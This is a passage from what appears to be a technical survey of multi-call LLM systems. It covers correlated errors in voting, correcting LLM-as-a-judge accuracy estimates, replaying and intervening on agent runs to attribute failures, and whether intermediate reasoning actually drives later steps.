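Answers from different calls can be correlated even if the calls do not influence each other. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Yi Liu, 2026) treats calls on the same question as independent but lets the success probability differ between questions. If every question has a success probability of 0.76, then $\rho = 0$ and a vote over three answers raises accuracy from 76% to 85%. If the model always solves 76% of the questions and never solves the rest, then $\rho = 1$ and voting leaves accuracy at 76%.

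Measurements of repeated calls to one model are closer to the second case. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. On a benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation among an item's ten judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten judgments were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model under the benchmark's standard prompt, they estimate that ten more judgments would raise the effective number of independent judgments from 1.116 to 1.123.

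Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers classified pairs of sentences and, in a further test called RewardBench, chose the better of two replies. On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same developer than between two from different developers. The table compares the panel's accuracy in percent with the accuracy predicted for independent judges with the same error rates.

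| Dataset | Best single judge | Vote of nine | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be disputes about the right label, because Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the effective number of judges was still only 2.7 on items with at least 80% human agreement, and 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. A developer would also need labelled data to identify the best judge before switching to it.

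Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and found the same tendency on a much larger scale. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different companies. Using better models may therefore make each vote more reliable but the votes more redundant.

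Two other estimates need more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. However, even sensible forecasts of the same event can have highly correlated errors, because an unexpected outcome shifts all their errors in the same direction. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models provide 1.6 independent evaluations, but its method also counts agreement on right answers as dependence, so five perfect classifiers would count as one. Kohli avoids this problem by correlating errors, and Zhang and Martinez avoid it by analysing correct and incorrect answers separately.

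### When more votes lower accuracy

Voting can also make a system less accurate. Chen, Davis and colleagues found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024) that GPT-3.5's accuracy on some question sets rose and then fell as they added votes. They attribute this to a mix of easy and hard questions. More votes help on the easy ones, where the model's most probable answer is right, and hurt on the hard ones, where it is wrong.

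Suppose 90% of the questions are easy and the model answers each correctly with probability 0.9. On the remaining 10%, its success probability is 0.4. With two possible answers, the accuracy is as follows:

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 91.0% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 92.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

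After seven votes, the easy questions have almost nothing left to gain, while the hard ones continue to get worse. If $\alpha$ is the share of easy questions and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success probabilities on easy and hard ones, the best number of votes is approximately

$$K^* = 2\; \frac{\log\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \dfrac{2p_1 - 1}{1 - 2p_2}\right)}{\log\!\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)},$$

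which gives 7.3 here. A 2024 version of the paper restricts this formula to cases where $\alpha$ is below a certain threshold, which is 0.4 for these success probabilities. The inequality seems to be the wrong way round, since accuracy rises and then falls in this example with $\alpha = 0.9$, and with $\alpha$ below 0.4 it would fall from the start. Yi Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, extends the analysis to any mixture of success probabilities and also finds that an early gain or loss need not last.

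A developer can check whether three votes will help by asking each question in a labelled test set twice. For a model with an accuracy above 50% on two-answer questions, Yi Liu proves that three votes must help if

$$P(\text{exactly one answer right}) > 2\, P(\text{both answers wrong}).$$

For example, suppose both answers are right on 65% of questions, exactly one on 25% and neither on 10%. One call is then right on 77.5% of questions, and a majority vote of three calls would be right on between 78.9% and 86.0%. This range holds for any distribution of difficulty, apart from sampling error in the three percentages. Using three votes instead of one can never change accuracy by more than half the rate at which the two answers disagree.

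In one of Yi Liu's tests, two answers from Qwen2.5 7B disagreed on only about 0.6% of questions, so voting could change almost nothing. In two other tests, the two-call data guaranteed that voting would gain at least 0.7 percentage points, and the actual gains with a third call were 3.2 and 4.7 points. Voting also changed which setup was better. With one call, Phi-4-mini at a high temperature scored 0.9 points below Llama 3.1 8B at a low temperature, but with five votes it scored 1.0 points above.

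### Correcting for a judge's errors

To measure accuracy, developers often use a model as the judge, and its errors change the result. A judge's *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge accepts a share

$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

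of all answers. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The help desk's check has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it returns "ok" for 75.6% of drafts. The correction gives

$$\frac{0.756 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.456}{0.6} = 0.76,$$

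the true accuracy. The uncorrected rate was nearly right only by luck, because this judge's two kinds of error cancel out at a true accuracy of 0.75. If the desk were right half the time, the judge would accept 60% of drafts, and if it were right 95% of the time, the judge would accept 87%. The judge therefore makes a gain of 45 points look like 27.

The correction has a cost in precision. Suppose the judge evaluates $n$ drafts, and people label $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect ones to estimate the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance

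$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\, \dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\, \dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}.$$

With 1,000 judged drafts and 100 human labels of each kind, the help desk's estimate is 76% plus or minus 9 points, at 95% confidence. If people graded 200 randomly chosen drafts without the judge, the margin would be 6 points. For this judge, the correction would save labelling effort only if the desk could reuse the labels in later evaluations.

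The denominator $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's $J$, is 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. When $J$ is small, the correction magnifies any error in its inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $J$ for Mistral Large judging answers to biology questions, and found 0.38 when the answers came from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when they came from Gemma 3 12B. At $J = 0.09$, a two-percentage-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a 22-point error in the corrected accuracy.

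Reusing a judge's error rates for a different model is risky. Suppose the help desk switches to a model that writes more convincing wrong answers. Its true accuracy is 70%, but the judge's specificity on its drafts falls to 0.5, so the judge accepts 0.63 + 0.15 = 78% of them. Correcting with the old specificity gives 80%, so the company would conclude that accuracy had risen from 76% when it had fallen to 70%. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real benchmark data, where the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Kim and colleagues describe one likely cause: a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, which happens more often with some models than with others.

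*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether the items in each pair were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs that people had labelled. The paper acknowledges that the correction assumes these rates stay constant across the larger set. When similar pairs are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate considerably. If the judge flagged 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected rate would be 2.1% with a specificity of 0.968, but 3.5% with a specificity of 0.98.

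The correction can also fail when a compound system uses the same judge to select outputs and to measure their accuracy. Suppose the desk sends only drafts that passed the check, then measures their accuracy with the same check. If the check repeats its verdicts, it accepts every draft, and the formula gives an accuracy of 117% when the true figure is 90.5%. The formula would give the right answer if the two verdicts were independent given whether the draft is correct, but the correlations that Zhang and Martinez measured make this unlikely.

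The same correlations make a popular method of estimating a judge's error rates without human labels unreliable. The method queries the judge several times about each item and treats its verdicts as independent given the true answer, so a judge that consistently repeats its mistakes looks almost perfect. Zhang and Martinez found that this method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value computed from human labels. Their method adds a parameter for the correlation, and on the balanced benchmark its intervals contained the right value about 90% of the time. It still performed poorly when $J$ was below 0.2. Labelling a tenth of the items greatly improved the estimates of overall accuracy but didn't help identify which individual answers were correct.

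### Four failure modes

Nicolini combines these problems into a scheme for diagnosing systems built around model calls. The scheme is one researcher's proposal, and the blog post includes no experiments to test it.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The system almost never produces a correct run | Better retrieval, context or division of the task |
| Selection | Correct runs exist, but the judge doesn't pick them | A better-trained judge, several critics, calibrated thresholds |
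| Dependence | Repeated runs share the same mistake | Different prompts, strategies or models |
| Composition | Steps work alone but fail together | Consistency checks between steps, or a new division of the task |

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 reached 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

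On a multiple-choice test, having a right answer among the candidates is weak evidence that any model knows it. If each question had four options, 15 random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. At least one model in the study was right on 98.4% of the questions, so this result only weakly supports the study's interpretation that the models collectively know the answers.

The vote's failure fits both selection, because the right answer was usually available but the vote did not pick it, and dependence, because the models shared misconceptions. Composition plays no part because the models answered separately. The scheme's remedies for dependence include using several models, but this system already used 15. The study instead recommends better individual models or grounding the answers in legal sources, which Nicolini lists as a remedy for coverage.

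The Dafny search program is just as hard to classify. At least one of the 30 runs produced the right specification, so coverage was not zero. Omitting the word "first" was a shared mistake, and a majority vote would have selected a specification with that error. Yet the researchers fixed the problem by restructuring the input, which changed what the model proposed.

In both cases the labels overlap, and the useful part of the scheme is the measurements it calls for. A developer can measure how often individual runs are right on each question, how well the judge separates right from wrong answers, how strongly errors correlate, and how each step performs on the text it actually receives. For the legal questions, measuring the correlation would have given the developer a reason not to spend money on more votes. But these measurements are averages over many runs. To find the step that caused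 a single failure, the developer has to change intermediate values and rerun the later steps.

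## Explaining an output by changing intermediate steps

Suppose the help desk has just sent a customer a wrong answer, and an engineer opens the trace. The engineer could ask three different questions about it:

- Which step was probably wrong, given that the answer was wrong?
- How often would the desk answer correctly if someone replaced a step, for example by always supplying a right summary?
- Would this customer have received a correct answer if the summary had been right and chance had otherwise played out in the same way?

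The engineer can use a posterior to find which step was probably wrong. To find out what replacing a step would do, the engineer performs an *intervention*, setting an intermediate value by hand and rerunning the rest of the program. Braberman and Bonomo-Braberman use different notation for posteriors and interventions in their Generation Networks. The question about this one customer is a *counterfactual*, and answering it requires an assumption about chance that no experiment can test.

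### The summary or the draft?

Two thirds of the help desk's wrong answers follow a wrong summary, as calculated earlier. To find out what better summaries would achieve, the engineer sets the summary to "right" in every run:

$$P_{\text{summary}=\text{right}}(\text{correct}) = 0.9.$$

This adds 0.14 to the original 0.76. If the engineer instead made the drafting call always answer correctly from a right summary, and changed nothing else, the desk would answer correctly with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, a gain of 0.08. Here the diagnosis and the intervention both favour working on the summary.

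They can also disagree. Suppose the summary were wrong in 80% of runs, but the drafting call did not use it and answered correctly 76% of the time whether the summary was right or wrong. Then 80% of wrong answers would follow a wrong summary, yet correcting the summaries would not make the answers more accurate.

The gains from separate repairs also aren't additive. Making both repairs adds 0.24, which is 0.02 more than the sum of the two gains, because the perfected drafting call also helps the runs with newly corrected summaries. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles such interactions with the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's contribution over every possible order of adding the steps. Repairing the summary adds 0.14 if it comes first and 0.16 if it comes second, for an average of 0.15. The drafting call averages 0.09, and the two averages sum to 0.24.

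### Easy and hard reports

In the help-desk program, the answer is correct 90% of the time when the summary is right, whether the first call wrote it or a person supplied it. Real logs can be misleading here because they mix easy and hard reports.

Suppose half of the reports are easy and half are hard. On easy reports, the summary is right with probability 0.9, and the answer after a right summary is correct with probability 0.9. On hard reports, both probabilities are 0.5. Among the logged runs with a right summary, the share of correct answers is

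$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.53}{0.70} \approx 0.757.$$

If a person supplied a right summary for every report, the share would be

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70.$$

The figure from the logs is too high because easy reports make up 64% of the runs with a correct summary but only half of all reports. If the logs recorded difficulty, the engineer could calculate the share for each kind of report and weight the two equally. Intervening gives the correct figure without that record, because the engineer replaces the summary for every report and reruns the drafting call.

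Many different summaries can be correct, so the intervention must also specify which one to supply. An expert's summary may be clearer than any the first call would write, in which case using it would overstate the benefit of improving that call. Correct summaries sampled from the call itself give a more realistic estimate.

### Replaying a run

Interventions are easier in a compound system than in most sciences because an engineer can often return the system to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. A model call retains nothing after it ends, so if the trace contains a call's full prompt, the engineer can edit the prompt and rerun the program from that point.

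Shah's software lets users intervene on intermediate steps of agent runs. It can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to another model. Its most basic operation resamples a step from the same model with the same history. If the run often ends differently after resampling, the outcome was still undecided at that step. Resampling each step of a 20-step run ten times, and rerunning the steps after it, takes about 2,100 model calls if each step makes one call and the new runs are as long as the original.

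Resampling a step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can look important because a later step was redrawn too. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which resampling still makes a statistically detectable difference. However, the selected step can depend on the number of reruns. In a help-desk run with a wrong summary and a wrong answer, redrawing both steps gives a correct answer 76% of the time, and redrawing only the answer gives one 20% of the time. Ten reruns are usually too few to distinguish 20% from zero, so the rule selects the summary. With 100 reruns, it selects the answer. The two success rates are therefore more informative than the selected step. Shah tested the method only on small artificial programs with known causes.

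Tools make replay harder. If an agent has mistakenly issued a refund, deleting the refund from the conversation doesn't return the money, so the edited run measures only the effect of changing what the model reads. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the engineer has to restore the tools to their state before the refund and rerun the system from that point.

Saving that state is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each run with a fixed rule in place of a model. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states with a tool failure rate of 5%, and in 20 with a rate of 20%, because the snapshots omitted the current position in the stream of random numbers. Once the snapshots included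 the position, every restored run matched the original. Comparing copies restored from the same snapshot would not have revealed the problem, because all five always agreed, and neither would checking the final grade, which never changed.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar problems when they re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. They compared the printed output, database changes and test results with those of the original runs. All three matched in 42 runs under the declared settings. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the 29 mismatches under the declared settings were harmless, since 25 concerned the expiry times of login tokens and 24 of those runs still reached the right final state.

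However, a match did not guarantee that the replays would behave the same way afterward. One run passed every check under both settings, although the two replays held different login tokens. Liu and Lu then continued both replays with code that logged out and tried to add a playlist using an earlier token. One replay added the playlist and the other denied access.

Shah notes that a hosted model can return different replies to the same request even at temperature 0, because rounding in the calculations depends on which other requests the provider processes at the same time. This rules out exact replay, but an engineer can still compare success rates over many reruns. Cached replies would spoil that comparison, because ten copies of one reply count as one sample. Reruns from the saved conversation also lack any hidden reasoning that the provider keeps between requests.

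### What would have happened in this very run

A same-run counterfactual keeps the random noise fixed and changes one step. To do this, one needs a model of how noise selects a reply. A common choice is the *Gumbel-max* method. It gives each option $i$ a noise value $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and selects

$$\arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + g_i).$$

This selects each option with exactly its probability $p_i$. Suppose the drafting call chooses among three pieces of advice, and correcting the summary rules one of them out:

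| Summary | Reset password | Reinstall | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the original run, the call recommended reinstalling, so "reinstall" had a higher total than "restart". Correcting the summary doubles both probabilities, which raises both totals equally, and "reinstall" is still chosen. Under Gumbel-max, the desk would certainly have given the same advice.

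Another common sampler draws a single number $u$ between 0 and 1 and assigns each option an interval. With the original summary, "reinstall" has the interval from 0.5 to 0.7, so $u$ must have been in that range. With the corrected summary, "restart" has the interval from 0.4 to 1, so the same $u$ would certainly have produced "restart".

Both samplers produce the same frequencies in every experiment, with or without the intervention, because each run produces advice for only one of the two summaries. An engineer who controls the sampler could work out the answer from its code and the value of $u$, but that answer would depend on the order in which the software lists the options, which has nothing to do with customer support.

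Even when the data don't determine a counterfactual probability, they sometimes limit it to a useful range. Suppose a help-desk run produces a wrong summary and a wrong answer. With only two outcomes, Gumbel-max is equivalent to comparing a single number $u$ with a threshold. The answer is correct if $u < 0.2$ after a wrong summary and if $u < 0.9$ after a right one. The wrong answer implies $u \ge 0.2$, so a right summary would have led to a correct answer with probability 0.7 / 0.8 = 87.5%. If the noise is instead drawn independently for each possible summary, the probability is 90%. As long as the noise in the summary call is independent of the noise in the answer call, every noise model that fits the data gives a probability between 87.5% and 100%.

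Shah leaves counterfactuals with fixed noise for whole replies to future work. Once two replies diverge, the tokens after that point in one have no natural counterparts in the other, so it is unclear which noise values to reuse.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

Most work on explaining failed runs has a model read the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset for testing this approach, with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest error whose correction would turn the failure into a success, assuming that the later steps also adjust correctly. This definition is counterfactual, but three experts applied it by reading logs and judging what would have happened, without correcting any steps and rerunning the systems. The annotation took them about 84 hours.

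GPT-4o's best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and its best method for finding the step was right 14.2%. Random guessing would find the step in about 12% of cases, averaged over the two parts of the dataset. Newer models did much better in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives accuracy in percent. In the GPT-4o rows, the model did not receive the right answer to the task.

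| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-crafted systems | Step, hand-crafted systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

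The comparison between years is only approximate, because the 2026 percentages are consistent with a test on 63 and 28 logs, about half of the dataset. Still, the improvement in finding the step is so large that the choice of logs probably doesn't explain it.

Uncertain labels limit what these scores can show. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the annotated failures and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these cases, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the certain labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

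A model can also score well on some benchmarks without analyzing the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. They then used replay to look for the earliest action after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such an action. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention the label marked that stopping point. On the failures where replay confirmed such an action, blaming the last step did barely better than chance.

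This also complicates another result from Zheng and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to find the faulty step from a model's activations. On the generated systems, the probe found 47.6% of the faulty steps with Qwen 7B, while the best of three prompting methods found 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model encodes which step is faulty even when its output doesn't identify it. However, the probe was trained on human labels, so it may have partly learned where in a log annotators tend to place the error.

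### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the system

Ma and colleagues treat a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. Their system, DoVer, divides a failed run into separate attempts and asks a model what went wrong in each. It then rewrites an instruction or plan at the suspected step and runs the rest three times. The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the Who&When tasks, 27.5% on an easier set of research questions and 49% on mathematics problems.

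On the two sets of research tasks, between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents could not follow the new instruction. In one case, DoVer instructed the web agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

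A successful rerun doesn't prove that the edit helped, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer, but not with rerunning the same step unedited. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this control. Its benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop. A model reads a failed run, then chooses one step and a replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, checks that every earlier observation is identical, and lets the original agent continue five times from the new action and five times from the old one. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

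Restarting at a random step with the agent's own action succeeded 27.7% of the time, compared with only 3.5% at the first irreversible action, although Canale and Soulis had selected the runs partly for a low success rate at that point. The chance of recovery can therefore vary a lot within a run, so the control has to use the same step as the edit.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures. None of the differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. In one run, the agent had sent an incomplete email after issuing several refunds. When the email was replaced, four or five of five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund, and successes fell from three of five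 to none.

This score measures whether a model can find a repair, which may come later than the original mistake. At the help desk, replacing the final answer with a correct one always repairs the run, even if the cause was a wrong summary. In practice, late repairs didn't always work as well. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when it had to change the last step.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures during a run, rather than find repairs afterwards. The models watched the same runs unfold without knowing which would fail, and could replace one action, but only just before an irreversible step. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate on the failing runs by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it had read the whole run.

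Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should require this kind of evidence before attributing a failure to something in an agent's history, and should measure how accurately the software restores the state. They describe Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When whose 12,326 labels come from inserting one known error into a replayed run. In another experiment they describe, a model explicitly corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same claims appeared in messages from a user, a tool or a memory instead of in its own reasoning. Someone reading only the log could have seen that the model missed a mistake, but not that the mistake's apparent source affected whether the model corrected it.

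### Resampling a single sentence

The same method works within a single call if the user has access to the model's written reasoning. The user cuts the text just before a sentence, samples a new sentence and everything after it, and compares the resulting answers with those sampled when the original sentence is kept. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, as an example. They note that this kind of resampling avoids most of the difficulties with replay because there is no environment to restore.

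The comparison must group sentences into meaning classes, so that rewordings of the same fact count together, as in a vote on free-text answers. Suppose 90% of continuations recommend a restart after the sentence "The error began after the update". When the model writes this sentence again, 60% of the new sentences state the same fact in other words, and 90% of their continuations still recommend a restart. The other 40% are about something else, and only 30% of their continuations recommend one. Overall, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of the new continuations recommend a restart, so drawing the sentence again lowers the rate by 24 points. Comparing the original only with sentences of a different meaning gives a drop of 60 points, which measures the effect of the fact it states.

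Even the larger figure can understate the fact's importance, because the model may mention the update again two sentences later. Deleting a sentence instead of resampling it can leave text that the model would never have written. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines an event's effect by deleting the event, but it also describes C3, a method that keeps the history fixed and samples alternative messages from one agent. All these tests show only how much the later text depends on the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning reflects the computation inside the model.

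### Which steps can affect which

*Dependency analysis* of the program's code can show, without running it, that some interventions will have no effect. At the help desk, the summary affects the answer and the answer affects the check, but the check can't affect the answer.

Böck and Cito (2026), in *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs with User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops*, developed a method that also covers loops. For every variable, it follows the assignments and branches that could have influenced its value back to the random draws behind them. A loop can produce any number of draws, but Böck and Cito prove that a program with $K$ sampling instructions still has a probability with $K$ factors:

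$$p(\text{trace}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(\text{trace}).$$

The Selection-Inference loop has four sampling instructions: selecting facts, inferring a new one, deciding whether to stop, and answering. Its probability therefore has four factors, whether it runs for one round or five. The factor for the inference call is conditioned on the selected facts but not on the question.

Böck and Cito use the factors to divide a program into *slices*, smaller programs that contain only what is needed to calculate one factor. If an algorithm changes one random value, it can recalculate only the factors that depend on that value. The same information could save model calls when an engineer replaces a step. In a system that summarises ten documents separately, for example, changing one summary would not require regenerating the other nine.

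The analysis is sound, meaning that it never misses a dependency, but it may include some that have no effect in practice. When an agent sends the whole conversation with every call, each step depends on every earlier one. With 20 calls, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible dependencies, compared with 19 in a chain where each call receives only the previous output. For such an agent, the analysis can't rule out any earlier step as a cause, and replacing a step means rerunning everything after it.

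LLMbda's `fork` and `clear` instructions remove some of these dependencies by limiting what a call receives. Only an experiment can show which of the remaining ones matter. If the help desk used one shared conversation, an engineer could keep the answer fixed, replace the summary and rerun the check many times. A change in how often the check returned "ok" would mean the summary influenced the verdict directly.

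## What the intermediate text reveals about the models

If people can read the strings that pass between calls, and those strings carry all the information one call gets from another, then the program and its trace explain how one call affects the next. But they don't explain why a call produced the string it did. An engineer who can see the help desk's summary, draft and verdict still can't tell why the first call produced that particular summary.

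### What a separate context rules out

The drafting call receives only the summary, so the customer's report can affect the draft only through the summary's text. With $R$, $S$ and $D$ for the report, the summary and the draft, information theory gives

$$I(R; D) \le I(R; S) \le H(S),$$

where $I$ measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another, and $H(S)$ is the entropy of the summary. A summary that can only be "yes" or "no" passes on at most one bit. If the customer insists that reinstalling will help and the summary leaves this out, the opinion cannot influence the draft.

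*CASE* (2026) uses the same structure to define faithful reasoning. An instruction $z$ may influence the answer $y$ only through the written reasoning $x$:

$$p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\; p(y \mid x).$$

A model that reasons and answers in one call can violate this formula, because the answer also depends on activations that the network computed from the instruction. A program can enforce it by giving a second call only $x$. However, *CASE* warns that forcing $x$ alone to determine $y$ can produce reasoning that just states the answer. A summary that reads "Tell them to reinstall" would satisfy the formula without explaining how the first call reached that advice.

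*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of separate contexts by using one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, in three ways on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned and answered in one context. With decomposition in one context, it split the question into subquestions and answered those first. With factored decomposition, separate calls answered the subquestions without seeing the original question, and a final call combined the results. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, two calls would each supply a date and the final call would compare them.

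| Measure, in percent or percentage points | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Decomposition, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by a mistake inserted in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes comes from splitting the question, even when the subquestions are answered in one context. Answering them in separate contexts cut the accuracy lost to the user's suggestion, which the reasoning never mentioned, by more than half compared with chain of thought. Decomposition in one context increased the loss. Some loss remained with separate contexts, probably because the calls that wrote the subquestions and the final answer still received the suggestion. In another test, making "A" the right answer in all the worked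 examples hardly affected any of the three methods.

The mistake test is also ambiguous because a system that accepts a false date counts as more faithful than one that corrects it. Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, partly because some subquestions made no sense without the original question.

### Whether later steps use the text they receive

No one seems to have directly replicated this experiment on recent models. The closest test is in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a person can steer a model by editing its intermediate text. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a weighted list as true or false, and the total determines the grade. The researchers changed some of the marks, asked the model for the grade again, and checked whether it matched the grade implied by the edited list.

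The table shows averages over twelve open models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Task | Intermediate structure | Decision matches the model's own structure | Decision matches before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | Weighted checklist | 63% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | Answers to subquestions | 70% | 46% |
| Claims about tables | Database query | 29% | 22% |
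| Predicting a program's output | Record of variable values | 46% | 23% |

The largest model, Qwen3 235B, fell from 74% to 16% on the programming task. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong coding models skip the edited record and work out the output directly from the function, which is still in the prompt. On chemistry grading, where the model needs the checklist to calculate the grade, the stronger models lost much less. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) injects errors into written reasoning and observes how the model continues. It likewise links the causal role of reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

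The gap nearly disappeared, falling below three points in most cases, when the model had to pass its structure to a tool that computed the decision. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from difficulty with the calculation rather than from ignoring the structure. The tool also receives only the structure, so it cannot take a shortcut from the original question. Instructing the model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth was much less reliable and sometimes made the results worse.

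Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to repair a run by hand. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because corrections were only possible where the model had made a mistake, and those questions were probably harder. Somov and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, so the percentages may not carry over to current reasoning models.

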